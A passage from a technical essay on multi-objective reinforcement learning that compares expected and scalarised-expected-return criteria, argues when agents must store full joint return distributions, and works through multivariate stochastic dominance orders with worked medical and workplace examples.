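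After the coin lands, one patient still has no bed. Suppose the patients could instead share the bed in shifts, for a guaranteed (0.45, 0.45). The numbers are then the same as in the treatment example, so the coin is better under SER and sharing is better under ESR. Mertens and colleagues list fairness among the reasons to use ESR. The disagreement is about whether people should have equal chances or equal results, and a utility function can express either view once the user has chosen the criterion.

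Someone who accepts the independence axiom can still value the coin toss by counting a fair procedure as part of the outcome. Losing a fair draw is then a different outcome from being passed over, and the designer can add procedural fairness as a third objective under ESR. This keeps the axiom, but someone has to notice the missing objective and measure it. Neither defence gives much support to SER when the objectives are one patient's own efficacy and comfort, because there is no group to be fair to and, with a single treatment, no long run.

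### Harm on several timescales

Some users care about more than one quantity at once, and Mertens and colleagues argue that no single criterion is enough for them. They try to show this with a simulation of three employees and three toxic tasks. Toxicologists distinguish acute exposure, which lasts up to 24 hours, from sub-acute exposure over weeks and chronic exposure over longer periods. Mertens and colleagues match acute harm with the utility of each day's reward, sub-acute harm with ESR over a 30-day run, and chronic harm with SER over many runs.

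After training three agents on one criterion each, Mertens and colleagues trained a fourth on all three together. It used an evolutionary method, which tries many variants of a policy and shifts towards those that score well. The score was the product of the average daily utility, the utility of the monthly totals and the utility of the average monthly totals. This agent moved employees between tasks but mostly gave the least skilled employee the most toxic task, even more often than the SER agent did. They conclude that the company needs more employees or better protection, and that an employer who looked only at the ESR or daily results might not notice this.

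The simulation is poor evidence for that conclusion. The table shows each employee's daily dose on each task, before noise.

| | Skill | Task 1 (toxicity 70) | Task 2 (toxicity 25) | Task 3 (toxicity 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Employee 1** | 0.75 | 17.5 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
| **Employee 2** | 0.60 | 28 | 10 | 4 |
| **Employee 3** | 0.20 | 56 | 20 | 8 |

An employee's monthly utility is close to 1 for low total doses, 0.5 at 400 and close to 0 for high ones. The ESR agent's rotation leaves every employee near 400, so their total utility is about 1.5. If employee 3 instead did task 1 all month, employee 1 did task 2 and employee 2 did task 3, their total doses without noise would be 1,680, 187.5 and 120, in that order. Their utilities would be about 0, 0.99 and 1, for a total of about 1.98. The daily noise would lower this total only slightly.

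Sacrificing employee 3 is therefore better than the even rotation under both ESR and SER. The ESR agent apparently hadn't found the best policy for its own criterion, and the difference between the two agents probably comes from their learning algorithms. The advantage of sacrificing employee 3 also contradicts Mertens and colleagues' initial intuition that SER would spread the exposure as evenly as possible. The curve is flat once an employee is far past the threshold, so further exposure makes almost no difference.

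The combined score has the same weakness. Multiplying the three utilities penalises a schedule that does badly on any timescale, but each utility is a sum over employees, so a schedule can score well on all three while one employee suffers severe harm. If the monthly utility were the product of the employees' utilities, the even rotation would score 0.5³ = 0.125 and the schedule that sacrifices one employee would score almost zero.

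The general argument does not depend on the simulation. A worker can stay under a daily limit every day and still exceed a monthly one, so an employer has to watch both. Mertens and colleagues give two other examples. A company may want a low average time per order to control costs, and also want to avoid very long waits for individual customers, who write bad reviews. In radiation therapy, doctors spread the dose over several sessions to limit damage to nearby organs, but the total must still be enough to kill the tumour.

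ESR can cover more of these cases than the claim suggests. A designer can use the non-linear daily curve to compute the harm from each day's dose and add it to the reward vector as an extra objective. The return vector then contains both the total dose and the total daily harm, and a single utility function can weigh them. For longer periods, the designer can lengthen the run. Mertens and colleagues mention sub-chronic exposure, which lasts up to about 90 days, and suggest summing three monthly doses. In the treatment example, this is N = 3, where neither the single run nor the long-run average is the right quantity. Treating the 90 days as one run makes this an ordinary ESR problem. It is harder to learn, though, because there are more objectives and three times as many steps before the run's utility is known.

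## Why an unknown utility function can require the whole return distribution

In *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance*, Hayes and colleagues argue that an agent working under ESR must keep a distribution over returns if it does not know the utility function. They illustrate this with two more lotteries. Lottery 3 pays (−20, 1) or (20, 3) with equal probability. Lottery 4 pays (0, 2) with probability 0.9 and (5, 2) with probability 0.1. Nobody can calculate the expected utility of either lottery until the user reveals the utility function. If the agent has stored the possible return vectors and their probabilities, the user can do the calculation then.

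Mean return vectors are not enough for this. They are (0, 2) for lottery 3 and (0.5, 2) for lottery 4, so lottery 4 Pareto-dominates lottery 3, and an agent that compared only the means would discard lottery 3. A user who would be ruined by a score below −10 should choose lottery 4. But a user who needs at least 10 on the first objective has a 50% chance of getting it with lottery 3 and no chance with lottery 4.

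The example shows that the return distribution is sufficient for evaluating a policy later, but not that it is necessary, since a summary with more information than the mean and less than the full distribution might also be enough.

### The premises of the argument

The argument for keeping the whole distribution has four premises:

1. The user judges policies by ESR.
2. The utility function may be non-linear, and could be any increasing function.
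3. Nobody knows the utility function while the agent is learning.
4. Once the function is known, the user must be able to evaluate the policies without collecting new data.

The agent must therefore keep the joint return distribution of every policy it may offer, or enough information for the user to reconstruct it. If any premise is false, less information is enough.

Without premise 1, the user judges policies by SER, so the mean return vector is enough for every utility function. The mean is also enough without premise 2, because utility is then linear.

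Without premise 3, we need only one number for each policy, its expected utility. Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *AETDICE*, show how to turn this case into an ordinary single-objective task. At each step, the agent's reward is the increase in the utility of the accrued reward. If a patient earns (4, 1) in the first month and (4, 4) in the second, and the utility is the product of the totals, the agent's reward is 4 in the first month and 40 − 4 = 36 in the second. These add up to 40, the utility of (8, 5). The agent has to observe the accrued reward, but it doesn't need a return distribution.

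Without premise 4, the agent can store the policies and forget their returns. When a user arrives, an engineer runs each policy in a simulator and averages the utilities. If utility lies between 0 and 1, a thousand runs give a standard error of at most 0.016. This is realistic for a reservoir with a good computer model, but not for a drug that doctors would have to test on another thousand patients. It also solves only half of the problem, because the agent must still decide which policies to store. If it decides by comparing means, it will discard lottery 3 before any user can ask for it. (How to compare whole distributions is the subject of the next section.)

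### Marginal distributions are not enough either

Storing a separate distribution for each objective would have been enough to keep lottery 3, but it fails in other cases. Suppose one policy yields (0, 1) or (1, 0) with equal probability, and another yields (0, 0) or (1, 1) with equal probability. Under both policies, each objective is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, so the marginal distributions are identical.

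| Utility function | (0, 1) or (1, 0) | (0, 0) or (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the two scores | 1 | 1 |
| Product of the two scores | 0 | 0.5 |
| Larger of the two scores | 1 | 0.5 |

The product suits a user who needs success on both objectives at once, and the larger score suits a user for whom one success is enough. The two users rank the policies in opposite orders. Because the policies have the same marginals, no calculation from the marginals could give both users the right answer.

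Marginals are sufficient if utility is a sum of separate functions, u(v) = f₁(v₁) + f₂(v₂), because then E[u(G)] = E[f₁(G₁)] + E[f₂(G₂)]. The functions can be non-linear. For example, a patient with utility √v₁ + √v₂ values each extra point of efficacy less than the one before, but the value of that point doesn't depend on comfort.

The joint distribution also matters to users who combine the objectives with fixed weights but care about more than the average total. Wiltzer, Farebrother and colleagues (2024), in *Foundations of Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the joint distribution gives the full distribution of any weighted sum of the returns, without new data. Under the doctor's policy of switching non-responders, for example, 10% of patients get an equally weighted score of at least 6, which can't be worked out from the marginals alone.

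### Why no smaller summary works for every utility function

If two joint distributions differ, at least one bounded continuous function has a different expectation under each, by a standard theorem of probability theory. This still holds if we allow only increasing functions, as utility functions are usually assumed to be.

To see why, choose a vector t of thresholds and a small number ε, and let

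u(v) = c₁(v) × c₂(v), where cᵢ(v) = (vᵢ − tᵢ)/ε, cut off below at 0 and above at 1.

This function is 0 if either objective is at or below its threshold and 1 if both exceed their thresholds by at least ε. It never decreases when an objective increases. As ε shrinks, E[u(G)] approaches the probability that both objectives exceed their thresholds. These probabilities for all t determine the joint distribution of G. For example, we can find the probability that G falls in any rectangle by adding and subtracting these probabilities at its four corners.

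Two different return distributions must therefore differ in at least one of these probabilities, and for a small enough ε the corresponding utility function gives them different expected utilities. A summary that is the same for both distributions cannot give the right value for both. (To make the function strictly increasing, we can add a tiny multiple of some bounded, strictly increasing function. If the multiple is small enough, the difference remains.)

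A utility function with few unknown parameters can still require the whole return distribution. The thresholds above are only two numbers, but an agent needs the whole distribution to be ready for any pair of them. The same is true when a user wants returns close to a target vector but has not yet chosen the target. Wiltzer and colleagues compare distributions using kernels, which are functions that measure how similar two vectors are. They call a kernel characteristic if the returns' average similarities to all fixed vectors together identify the distribution. One such kernel is based on ordinary distance, so the average distances from the returns to all possible targets also identify the distribution.

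In some tasks, the whole return distribution can be described with a few numbers. Each of the doctor's patients ends with one of four known results, so three probabilities are enough. The two marginals and the covariance of −1.8 also suffice here. The chance of (8, 5) is 0.5 × 0.4 plus the covariance divided by the product of the two ranges, 6 × 3, which gives 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10. In general, however, as Wiltzer and colleagues note, return distributions have infinitely many degrees of freedom even in tasks with finitely many states, so agents store approximations. How much the approximation error matters depends on the user. Recording a comfort score of 3 as 2.9 hardly changes the product of the scores, but it would make a patient who needs at least 3 wrongly reject the treatment.

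### Which summaries suffice for which utility functions

The agent can store much less than the whole return distribution if every possible utility function is a weighted sum of the same K known functions, u = a₁φ₁ + … + a_Kφ_K. Then E[u(G)] = a₁E[φ₁(G)] + … + a_KE[φ_K(G)], so the agent can store just the K expectations and the user can supply the weights later.

| Possible utility functions | Sufficient summary of a policy | Size for two objectives |
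|---|---|---|
| Weighted sums of the objectives | Mean return vector | 2 numbers |
| Quadratic functions | Means, variances and covariance | 5 numbers |
| A list of K functions, or weighted sums of them | Expected utility under each function | K numbers |
| Sums of one function per objective | Marginal distributions | No fixed size |
| All increasing functions | Joint return distribution | No fixed size |

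The product and the sum of squares are both quadratic, so five numbers are enough for either, but not for a user with a minimum requirement. Suppose two treatments have the same efficacy for everyone. The first gives a comfort of 4 or 6 with equal probability. The second gives 5 with probability 3/4, 3 with probability 1/8 and 7 with probability 1/8. Both have a mean comfort of 5 and a variance of 1. A patient who needs at least 4 is always satisfied with the first treatment but only 87.5% of the time with the second, while a patient who needs 7 can be satisfied only with the second.

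A short list of utility functions is plausible when a few organisations use the system, each with its own rules. A clinic with three patient groups could store three expected utilities for every policy. But the list must be complete, because a fourth group's expected utility generally cannot be calculated from the other three.

The agent also has to be able to learn the summary. Reinforcement learning usually works backwards from one state to the one before, and moments (the expectations of powers of the return) fit this procedure. If r is the reward now and G′ is the return from the next state onwards, then

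E[(r + γG′)²] = r² + 2γrE[G′] + γ²E[G′²].

The right-hand side contains only the first two moments at the next state. *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves that the first K moments can always be updated exactly in this way. Among finite sets of expectations, only the moments and sets equivalent to them have this property. Without discounting there are further possibilities. As *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows, the expectations of Gᵏ·exp(λG), for k from 0 up to some limit, can then be updated exactly too. Both results are for a single objective, but the update for a product of two returns works similarly:

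E[(r₁ + γG₁′)(r₂ + γG₂′)] = r₁r₂ + γr₁E[G₂′] + γr₂E[G₁′] + γ²E[G₁′G₂′].

Thresholds do not fit this procedure because the score a patient still needs depends on the score so far. Suppose a patient needs a total efficacy of 8 over two months. A patient who scored 4 in the first month needs at least 4 in the second, while one who scored 1 needs at least 7, so the agent must consider a different probability for each. Even if the requirement is known and one number per policy is enough at the end, the agent must track accrued rewards or many thresholds along the way.

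### Asking the user first

The most direct way to avoid needing the whole return distribution is to find out the utility function before or during learning. In their practical guide, Hayes and colleagues describe an interactive scenario in which the agent shows the user several possible solutions, the user ranks them, and the agent uses the rankings to guide further learning. They cite 2018 work by Zintgraf and colleagues that fits a statistical model of the utility function to such comparisons, using the fact that utility increases in every objective.

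Even a few answers can let the agent use a smaller summary. For example, if they show that the value of comfort does not depend on efficacy, the agent can keep the marginal distributions instead of the joint distribution.

But answers that fit one utility function usually fit others too. A patient who prefers a certain (5, 5) to a certain (8, 2) might be maximising the product of the scores, which is 25 for the first and 16 for the second, or the smaller score, which is 5 and 2. These two functions disagree about (9, 3) and (4, 4). The product is higher for (9, 3), at 27 against 16, but the smaller score is higher for (4, 4), at 4 against 3. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves a stronger result for one objective. In some tasks, two utility functions are both fully consistent with an expert's behaviour, yet a policy that is almost optimal for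 one is far from optimal for the other. This limits what an agent can learn by watching someone perform a single task, though a well-chosen question about other options could still distinguish the two functions.

Users also change their minds. The guide's "review and adjust" scenario includes a traffic controller trained to limit total pollution. When people look at a map of the results, they find high levels around a school and decide to make pollution in sensitive areas a separate objective. Asking users for their preferences beforehand would not have revealed this one. A stored return distribution would not have helped either, because it covers only the objectives already being measured.

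### One network for many utility functions

The networks described earlier, which take preference weights as an extra input, can be extended to non-linear utility. The designer chooses a family of utility functions, such as those defined by two minimum requirements, and trains the network on many members of the family. In this example, a user later enters the two minimums and gets a suitable policy. This method doesn't need to store return distributions, because the agent is always given the utility function during training.

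The network, however, covers only the chosen family of utility functions. A user who turns out to care about the product of the scores needs a new round of training. With stored return distributions, the same user could at least evaluate the existing policies, though the best policy for the product might not be among them.

A related approach uses successor features, which are the expected discounted totals of chosen features of the states an agent visits. The user can then combine these totals using any weights. Mertens and colleagues point out that successor features cannot in general be used for SER or ESR with non-linear utility, because the method allows only weighted sums. We could get around this by adding a feature for each possible return vector, equal to 1 if the run ends with that vector and 0 otherwise. However, without discounting, the expected values of these features are the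 joint return distribution. For the doctor's policy, they are 0.10, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20, and weighting each by the utility of its return vector gives the ESR.

*Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) addresses how agents can handle new non-linear objectives without further training. These objectives depend on how often the agent is expected to visit each state. The paper notes that most existing algorithms for such problems solve one objective at a time and have had little testing on high-dimensional problems. Expected visits are averages over runs, so they do not generally determine ESR unless the state includes the accrued reward.

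### Averaging over possible users

A designer with a rough idea of what users want can express it as a prior that gives each possible utility function a probability. Whether the agent can then ignore the individual functions depends on when the user's preferences become known.

If the agent must commit to one policy beforehand, the prior collapses to a single utility function. Let user type k have utility uₖ and probability pₖ. As long as the user's type has no effect on the returns, the average expected utility of a policy is

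p₁E[u₁(G)] + p₂E[u₂(G)] + … = E[p₁u₁(G) + p₂u₂(G) + …] = E[ū(G)],

where ū is the average utility function. The designer knows ū, so premise 3 no longer holds and one number per policy is enough. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proves the corresponding result for uncertain rewards, adapting a theorem that Ramachandran and Amir published in 2007. Any policy that is optimal for the mean reward function also maximises the expected return when the true reward function is uncertain.

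If users choose after learning their own preferences, the calculation is different. Each user takes the best policy on the menu, so the value of the menu is

p₁ · max E[u₁(G)] + p₂ · max E[u₂(G)] + …,

where each maximum is over the policies on the menu. The maximum now comes before the average over users, and we can't merge the utility functions. Suppose that half of all patients care only about efficacy and half only about comfort, and that a clinic has three treatments with certain results. The strong drug gives (8, 2), the mild drug gives (2, 8) and a compromise gives (5.5, 5.5). If the clinic must give everyone the same treatment, the average utilities are 5, 5 and 5.5, so the compromise is best. If patients can choose, a menu with the strong and mild drugs gives each of them 8. An agent trained on the average utility function would have produced only the compromise, which no patient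 would pick from the full menu.

In *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) show that averaging over reward functions can remove the signal a model needs to learn. They trained a small language model to write sequences of whole numbers under two reward functions. One gives +1 if all the numbers match the last number of the prompt in being odd or even and −1 if none do, and the other does the reverse. The average reward of every answer is zero, so the model learned nothing from ordinary training. Their own method samples several answers, takes the best score under each reward function, then averages those best scores. With this method, the model learned to produce both kinds of answer, each about half of the time.

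A prior does not by itself reduce what the agent must store when users choose later. In the clinic example, two expected utilities per policy are enough because there are only two types of patient. If the prior covers every pair of minimum requirements, the agent again needs the whole joint distribution.

### Three kinds of distribution that are easy to confuse

The word "distribution" has appeared in two senses so far, and a third is common in the literature. The return distribution describes how returns vary between runs of one policy. A prior over utility functions describes what the designer does not know about the user. An agent may also have a distribution over a policy's mean return or expected utility, which describes its uncertainty about that value.

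More data makes the estimate of a policy's mean return more precise but doesn't reduce the randomness of individual returns. Efficacy under the doctor's policy is 8 or 2 with equal probability, which gives a standard deviation of 3. The estimate of mean efficacy has a standard error of 0.3 after 100 patients and 0.03 after 10,000, but the next patient's efficacy will still be 8 or 2 with equal probability. The doctor also learns nothing from treating more patients about how the next one weighs efficacy against comfort, and can learn this only by asking questions or observing choices.

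GX-Chen and colleagues similarly distinguish randomness in outcomes, which researchers on return distributions usually study, from uncertainty about the reward function, which is more familiar from Bayesian methods. In *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance*, Hayes and colleagues describe their earlier algorithm, distributional Monte Carlo tree search, as computing a posterior distribution over expected utility, which represents uncertainty about an estimate. The algorithm requires the utility function in advance, so although it is called distributional, it cannot be used when that function is unknown.

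An agent that applies a non-linear utility function to its distribution over the mean return will, after many runs, get a value close to the policy's SER. If the user needs the ESR, that value can be badly wrong.

### Goals that are not expected utilities

In June 2026, GX-Chen and colleagues objected that ESR cannot express some goals at all. Suppose that a language model has two equally good answers, A and B, and that its designers want it to give each of them half of the time. One reward function pays 1 for A and the other pays 1 for B, so the reward vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the model gives answer A with probability p, its ESR is

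p · u(1, 0) + (1 − p) · u(0, 1).

This is a straight line in p. If the two utilities are equal, every p is equally good. Otherwise, the model should always give the answer with the higher utility. So no utility function makes p = 0.5 the only optimum.

The objection is correct, but it concerns premise 1 and gives no reason to store less. The joint return distribution contains p, so designers who want variety can obtain p from it. In this example, they could also use the mean return vector, which is (p, 1 − p). With the product as the utility function, SER is p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5. GX-Chen and colleagues accept that such a mixture can maximise SER. They object that SER is harder to optimise, because the usual sample estimate of the direction of improvement is biased, and that SER uses only the mean returns.

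ESR can also reward variety if we redefine a run. The method of GX-Chen and colleagues scores a set of answers rather than a single answer. With two answers per set, we can treat the pair as one run and add their reward vectors, which gives (2, 0), (1, 1) or (0, 2). If utility is 1 for (1, 1) and 0.5 otherwise, the ESR of two independent answers equals their score under that method. It is 0.75 for p = 0.5 and 0.5 for a model that always gives the same answer. The random policy is best only because the model draws the two answers independently. A model that remembered its first answer could always give the other one next and score 1.

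Whether this objection matters depends on the user. A company whose model answers thousands of similar questions may want variety across answers. But a patient who takes a treatment once gains nothing if other patients get a different result, so the objection does not affect the case for ESR for that patient.

Kim and colleagues study a broader class of goals, in which several utility functions each apply to single runs and a further function combines their expectations. For example, a mediator could maximise the product of a patient's and an insurer's expected utilities. In general, this product is not the expected value of any single utility function, but anyone with the joint return distribution can compute both expectations and multiply them.

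The joint return distribution is not enough for goals that depend on how the return accumulates. For example, the alternating treatment from the comparison of the three criteria has the same return vector, (4, 4), as a treatment that earns (2, 2) in both months. But if the two rewards are multiplied each month and the products are added, the total is 0 for the alternating treatment and 8 for the other.

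## How to rank return distributions without knowing the utility function

An agent that stores return distributions still has to decide which policies to keep. It can safely discard a policy if another has at least as high an expected utility under every increasing utility function a user might have. There are infinitely many such functions, so researchers compare the distributions instead of testing each function. A single comparison is enough for one objective, but it splits into three different comparisons when there are several, and some papers on ESR treat these as one.

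### One objective

The cumulative distribution function (CDF) of a return X gives the probability that X ends at or below each level z:

F_X(z) = P(X ≤ z).

X first-order stochastically dominates Y if F_X(z) ≤ F_Y(z) for every z. A result of z or less is then never more likely under X than under Y. The table compares the efficacy of three policies. Policy A, the doctor's policy of switching non-responders, gives 8 or 2 with equal probability. Policy B gives 5, 2 or 1 with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and policy C always gives 5.

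| Probability of efficacy at or below | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| **B** | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A dominates B because no number in A's row is higher than the number below it in B's row. Neither A nor C dominates the other, because C is better for a patient who needs at least 4 and A is better for one who needs at least 6.

X dominates Y exactly when every increasing utility function gives X at least as high an expected utility. To prove the first half, suppose that all returns lie between a and b. F_X is 0 just below a and 1 at b, so integration by parts gives

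E[u(X)] = u(b) − ∫ u′(z) F_X(z) dz,

with the integral running from a to b. Subtracting the same formula for Y leaves

E[u(X)] − E[u(Y)] = ∫ u′(z) [F_Y(z) − F_X(z)] dz.

The slope u′ is never negative because u is increasing, and the bracket is never negative because X dominates Y, so the difference is at least zero. The difference is positive if u is strictly increasing and the two CDFs differ.

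For the other half, suppose that F_X(t) > F_Y(t) at some level t. A user who needs more than t has a utility of 1 above t and 0 otherwise. This user's expected utility is 1 − F_X(t) under X, which is less than the 1 − F_Y(t) under Y. (As in the previous section, a small change makes this function strictly increasing without affecting the ranking.)

Tarp and Østerdal (2007), in *Multivariate Discrete First Order Stochastic Dominance*, describe a third equivalent condition that is easier to picture: we can turn X into Y by moving probability from better results to worse ones. For instance, to turn A into B, we move a probability of 0.4 from 8 to 5, 0.1 from 8 to 2, and 0.2 from 2 to 1.

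### Three orders for several objectives

With one objective, the chance of ending at or below z and the chance of exceeding z add up to 1, so it makes no difference which we compare. With two objectives, a return can exceed one threshold but not the other, so the two chances can add up to less than 1. Under the doctor's policy, 20% of patients end at or below 2 in both scores and 10% exceed 2 in both. There are three natural ways to extend the order.

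- **CDF dominance:** for every vector v, the probability of ending at or below v in all objectives is no higher under X.
- **Survival dominance:** for every vector v, the probability of exceeding v in all objectives is no lower under X.
- **The full stochastic order:** for every upper set, the probability of ending in the set is no lower under X.

*Some Theory of Stochastic Dominance* (Mosler and Scarsini, 1991) defines an upper set as a set that contains every vector at least as high in all objectives as one of its members. With two objectives, "both scores are at least 5", "at least one score is at least 5" and "the scores add up to at least 10" all describe upper sets. With one objective, the only upper sets are the ranges above some level, so the three orders are the same.

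The full stochastic order holds exactly when every increasing utility function gives X at least as high an expected utility. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, then

E[u(X)] = ∫ P(u(X) > c) dc,

with c running from 0 to 1. Because u is increasing, the vectors with utility above c form an upper set, so X has at least as high a probability as Y at every c. Conversely, if X reaches some upper set less often than Y, a user who only wants to reach that set is better off with Y. Tarp and Østerdal credit this equivalence to several earlier authors, among them Levhari, Paroush and Peleg (1975), in *Efficiency analysis for multivariate distributions*.

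The full order implies both of the others, but CDF dominance and survival dominance can rank the same two policies in opposite orders. An example is the pair of policies with identical marginals from the previous section, where the first yields (0, 1) or (1, 0) and the second yields (0, 0) or (1, 1). The probability that both returns are at most 0 is 0 for the first policy and 0.5 for the second, and the probability that both exceed 0 has the same values. The first policy CDF-dominates the second, and the second survival-dominates the first.

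This happens whenever two different distributions have the same marginals and either order ranks them. For any return vector,

P(X₁ > v₁ and X₂ > v₂) = 1 − F₁(v₁) − F₂(v₂) + F(v₁, v₂),

where F is the joint CDF, and F₁ and F₂ are the CDFs of the two objectives. If the marginals are equal, a policy that is less likely to fail on both objectives is less likely, by the same amount, to succeed on both.

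Even CDF dominance and survival dominance together do not imply the full order. Suppose X takes the values (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 2), and Y takes the values (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0), each with probability 1/3. Checking the nine points of the grid shows that X dominates Y in both senses. But a user who needs a total of at least 2 gets it with probability 1/3 under X and 2/3 under Y.

### Which users each order covers

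An agent that uses CDF dominance or survival dominance must make an assumption about how the objectives interact. Levy and Levy, in *Multivariate decision-making*, note that even with two dimensions, a partial ordering requires knowing the utility function's cross derivatives. The full order is the exception, since it requires only that utility increases. The cross derivative u₁₂ measures how the value of an extra point on one objective changes as the other objective rises. If utility is the product of an efficacy score and a comfort score, an extra point of efficacy adds utility equal to the current comfort score, so u₁₂ = 1. When utility is a sum of separate functions of each score, u₁₂ = 0.

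The sign that goes with each order follows from integrating by parts once for each objective. Let b be an upper limit for both returns, and write u₁ and u₂ for the slopes of u in each objective. Then

E[u(X)] = u(b, b) − ∫ u₁(s, b) F₁(s) ds − ∫ u₂(b, t) F₂(t) dt + ∬ u₁₂(s, t) F(s, t) ds dt.

Suppose X CDF-dominates Y. Then X's joint CDF is nowhere higher than Y's. The same is true of its marginal CDFs, because setting one threshold to b in the joint CDF gives the marginal CDF of the other objective. Lower values of F₁ and F₂ never reduce expected utility, because their terms have a minus sign and the slopes are non-negative. Lower values of F are guaranteed not to reduce it only if u₁₂ ≤ 0. CDF dominance therefore guarantees that users with a non-positive cross derivative get at least as much expected utility from X as from Y.

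We can also integrate upwards from a lower limit a. Let S(s, t) be the probability of exceeding s on the first objective and t on the second, and let S₁ and S₂ be the corresponding probabilities for each objective alone. Then

E[u(X)] = u(a, a) + ∫ u₁(s, a) S₁(s) ds + ∫ u₂(a, t) S₂(t) dt + ∬ u₁₂(s, t) S(s, t) ds dt.

Every sign is now positive, so higher survival probabilities are sure to help if the cross derivative u₁₂ is non-negative. The guarantee from survival dominance therefore holds for users whose utility functions meet this condition.

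Some utility functions have kinks or jumps and therefore no cross derivative everywhere. Mosler and Scarsini use differences instead. For two levels of each score, the relevant quantity is

u(high, high) − u(high, low) − u(low, high) + u(low, low).

The next table applies this test to functions of two non-negative scores.

| Utility function | Sign of the difference | Order that gives a guarantee |
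|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, sum of squares, √v₁ + √v₂ | Zero | CDF or survival dominance |
| Larger of the two scores, √(v₁ + v₂) | Zero or negative | CDF dominance |
| Product, smaller score, a minimum for each score | Zero or positive | Survival dominance |
| A minimum for the total | Either | Full order only |

In economic terms, the objectives are substitutes if the cross derivative is negative and complements if it is positive. Atkinson and Bourguignon (1982), in *The Comparison of Multi-Dimensioned Distributions of Economic Status*, applied such conditions from portfolio theory to measuring inequality. Range and Østerdal (2013), in *Checking Bivariate First Order Dominance*, point out that Atkinson and Bourguignon used the name "first order dominance" for an order that is weaker than the full one and suits substitutes. The name has therefore referred to two different orders for decades,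 which probably explains some of the confusion in reinforcement learning.

With more than two objectives, the signs of higher-order mixed differences also matter. Mosler and Scarsini show that survival dominance corresponds to utility functions whose mixed differences are all non-negative, however many objectives they involve. For CDF dominance the required signs alternate, with non-positive differences for two objectives, non-negative for three, and so on. *Dominance Conditions for Multivariate Utility Functions* (Scarsini, 1988) gives such conditions for any number of objectives. Tarp and Osterdal's complaint that these higher-order signs are hard to interpret seems fair, since few doctors could say whether the effect of comfort on the value of efficacy grows or shrinks with the cost of the treatment.

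### Multivariate risk aversion

A user whose utility function has a non-positive cross derivative is called multivariate risk-averse, a term from a 1975 paper by Scott Richard. Mosler and Scarsini characterise these users by how they choose between two coin flips. The first flip gives either a low score on both objectives or a high score on both. The second gives a high score on one objective and a low score on the other, and the coin decides which objective gets the high score. A multivariate risk-averse user never strictly prefers the first flip, whatever the low and high scores are.

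Röpke and colleagues write, more loosely, that such a user always avoids the lottery with the worst possible outcome. That is true of the two coin flips but not of lotteries in general. For example, a user who adds up the scores has a cross derivative of zero and so belongs to the class, but would still take a 99% chance of (10, 10) and a 1% chance of (0, 0) over a guaranteed (1, 1).

Multivariate risk aversion is also easy to confuse with ordinary risk aversion. A user who maximises the sum of squares seeks risk on each objective because the function is convex, but counts as multivariate risk-averse because its cross derivative is zero. A user who maximises the smaller of two scores has a concave utility function, which normally indicates risk aversion, but prefers a coin flip between two low scores and two high ones to a flip that decides which objective gets the high score and which the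 low. With scores of 0 and 1, the first flip has an expected utility of 0.5 and the second has an expected utility of 0.

We also can't tell whether a user is multivariate risk-averse from their choices between guaranteed outcomes. The product v₁ × v₂ and its logarithm, log v₁ + log v₂, rank all positive vectors in the same order, so users with these two utility functions would choose the same policies under SER. Under ESR their choices can differ. A fair coin flip between (1, 2) and (2, 1) has an expected product of 2, and one between (1, 1) and (2, 2) has an expected product of 2.5. With the logarithm, both flips have an expected utility of log 2. The user with the logarithm is multivariate risk-averse and the user with the product is not, although both want a balance between the objectives. To find out which order to use, a designer has to ask the user to choose between coin flips like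 these. Each answer settles the sign only for the scores in that question, so the designer should ask about several sets of scores.

### ESR dominance

Hayes and colleagues introduced ESR dominance in *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* to compare policies when the utility function is unknown. Under the first of their three definitions, a random return X dominates another, Y, if, for every increasing utility function u and every vector v, u(X) is at least as likely as u(Y) to exceed u(v), and strictly more likely for some v. Without the strictness requirement, this is the full stochastic order.

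An agent can't evaluate that definition directly because it does not know u. Hayes and colleagues therefore replace "has a higher utility than v" with "Pareto-dominates v", which gives a survival form. They then give a CDF form, in which the joint CDF of X is nowhere higher than that of Y and somewhere lower. They write that either form can be used. (A vector that ties with v on one objective can still Pareto-dominate it, so their survival form differs slightly from survival dominance when returns fall exactly on a threshold.)

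The replacement works for one objective, where a higher return always means a higher utility and vice versa. With two objectives, a vector can have a higher utility than v without Pareto-dominating it. For example, a user who adds up the scores prefers (0, 3) to (1, 1). Pareto comparisons leave out these cases, and the three definitions are no longer equivalent.

The same paper's theorem for two objectives does assume a non-positive cross derivative, and it derives a higher expected utility from the CDF condition much as above. But the definitions and the theorem that follow drop this restriction and refer to all decision makers with a monotonically increasing utility function. Hayes and colleagues mention that Atkinson and Bourguignon treated non-negative cross derivatives, but leave that case to future work. It requires a different test, which compares survival probabilities instead of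 CDFs.

Röpke and colleagues instead describe the earlier work as implicitly assuming that the objectives' returns are independent. Under that assumption the problem disappears, because all three orders agree. If the returns are independent under both policies, CDF dominance implies that X is at least as good as Y on each objective alone. We can then replace Y's first return with X's, and then its second, and the one-objective theorem shows that neither step lowers the expected utility of any increasing u. But independence is a strong assumption when objectives conflict, and it fails for the doctor's policy.

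### Distributional dominance

Röpke and colleagues start from CDF dominance and add a condition. X distributionally dominates Y if X CDF-dominates Y and, for at least one objective, the marginal distribution of X strictly dominates that of Y. They explain the extra condition with this example.

| Return vector | (2, 2) | (2, 4) | (4, 2) | (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Probability under X** | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
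| **Probability under Y** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

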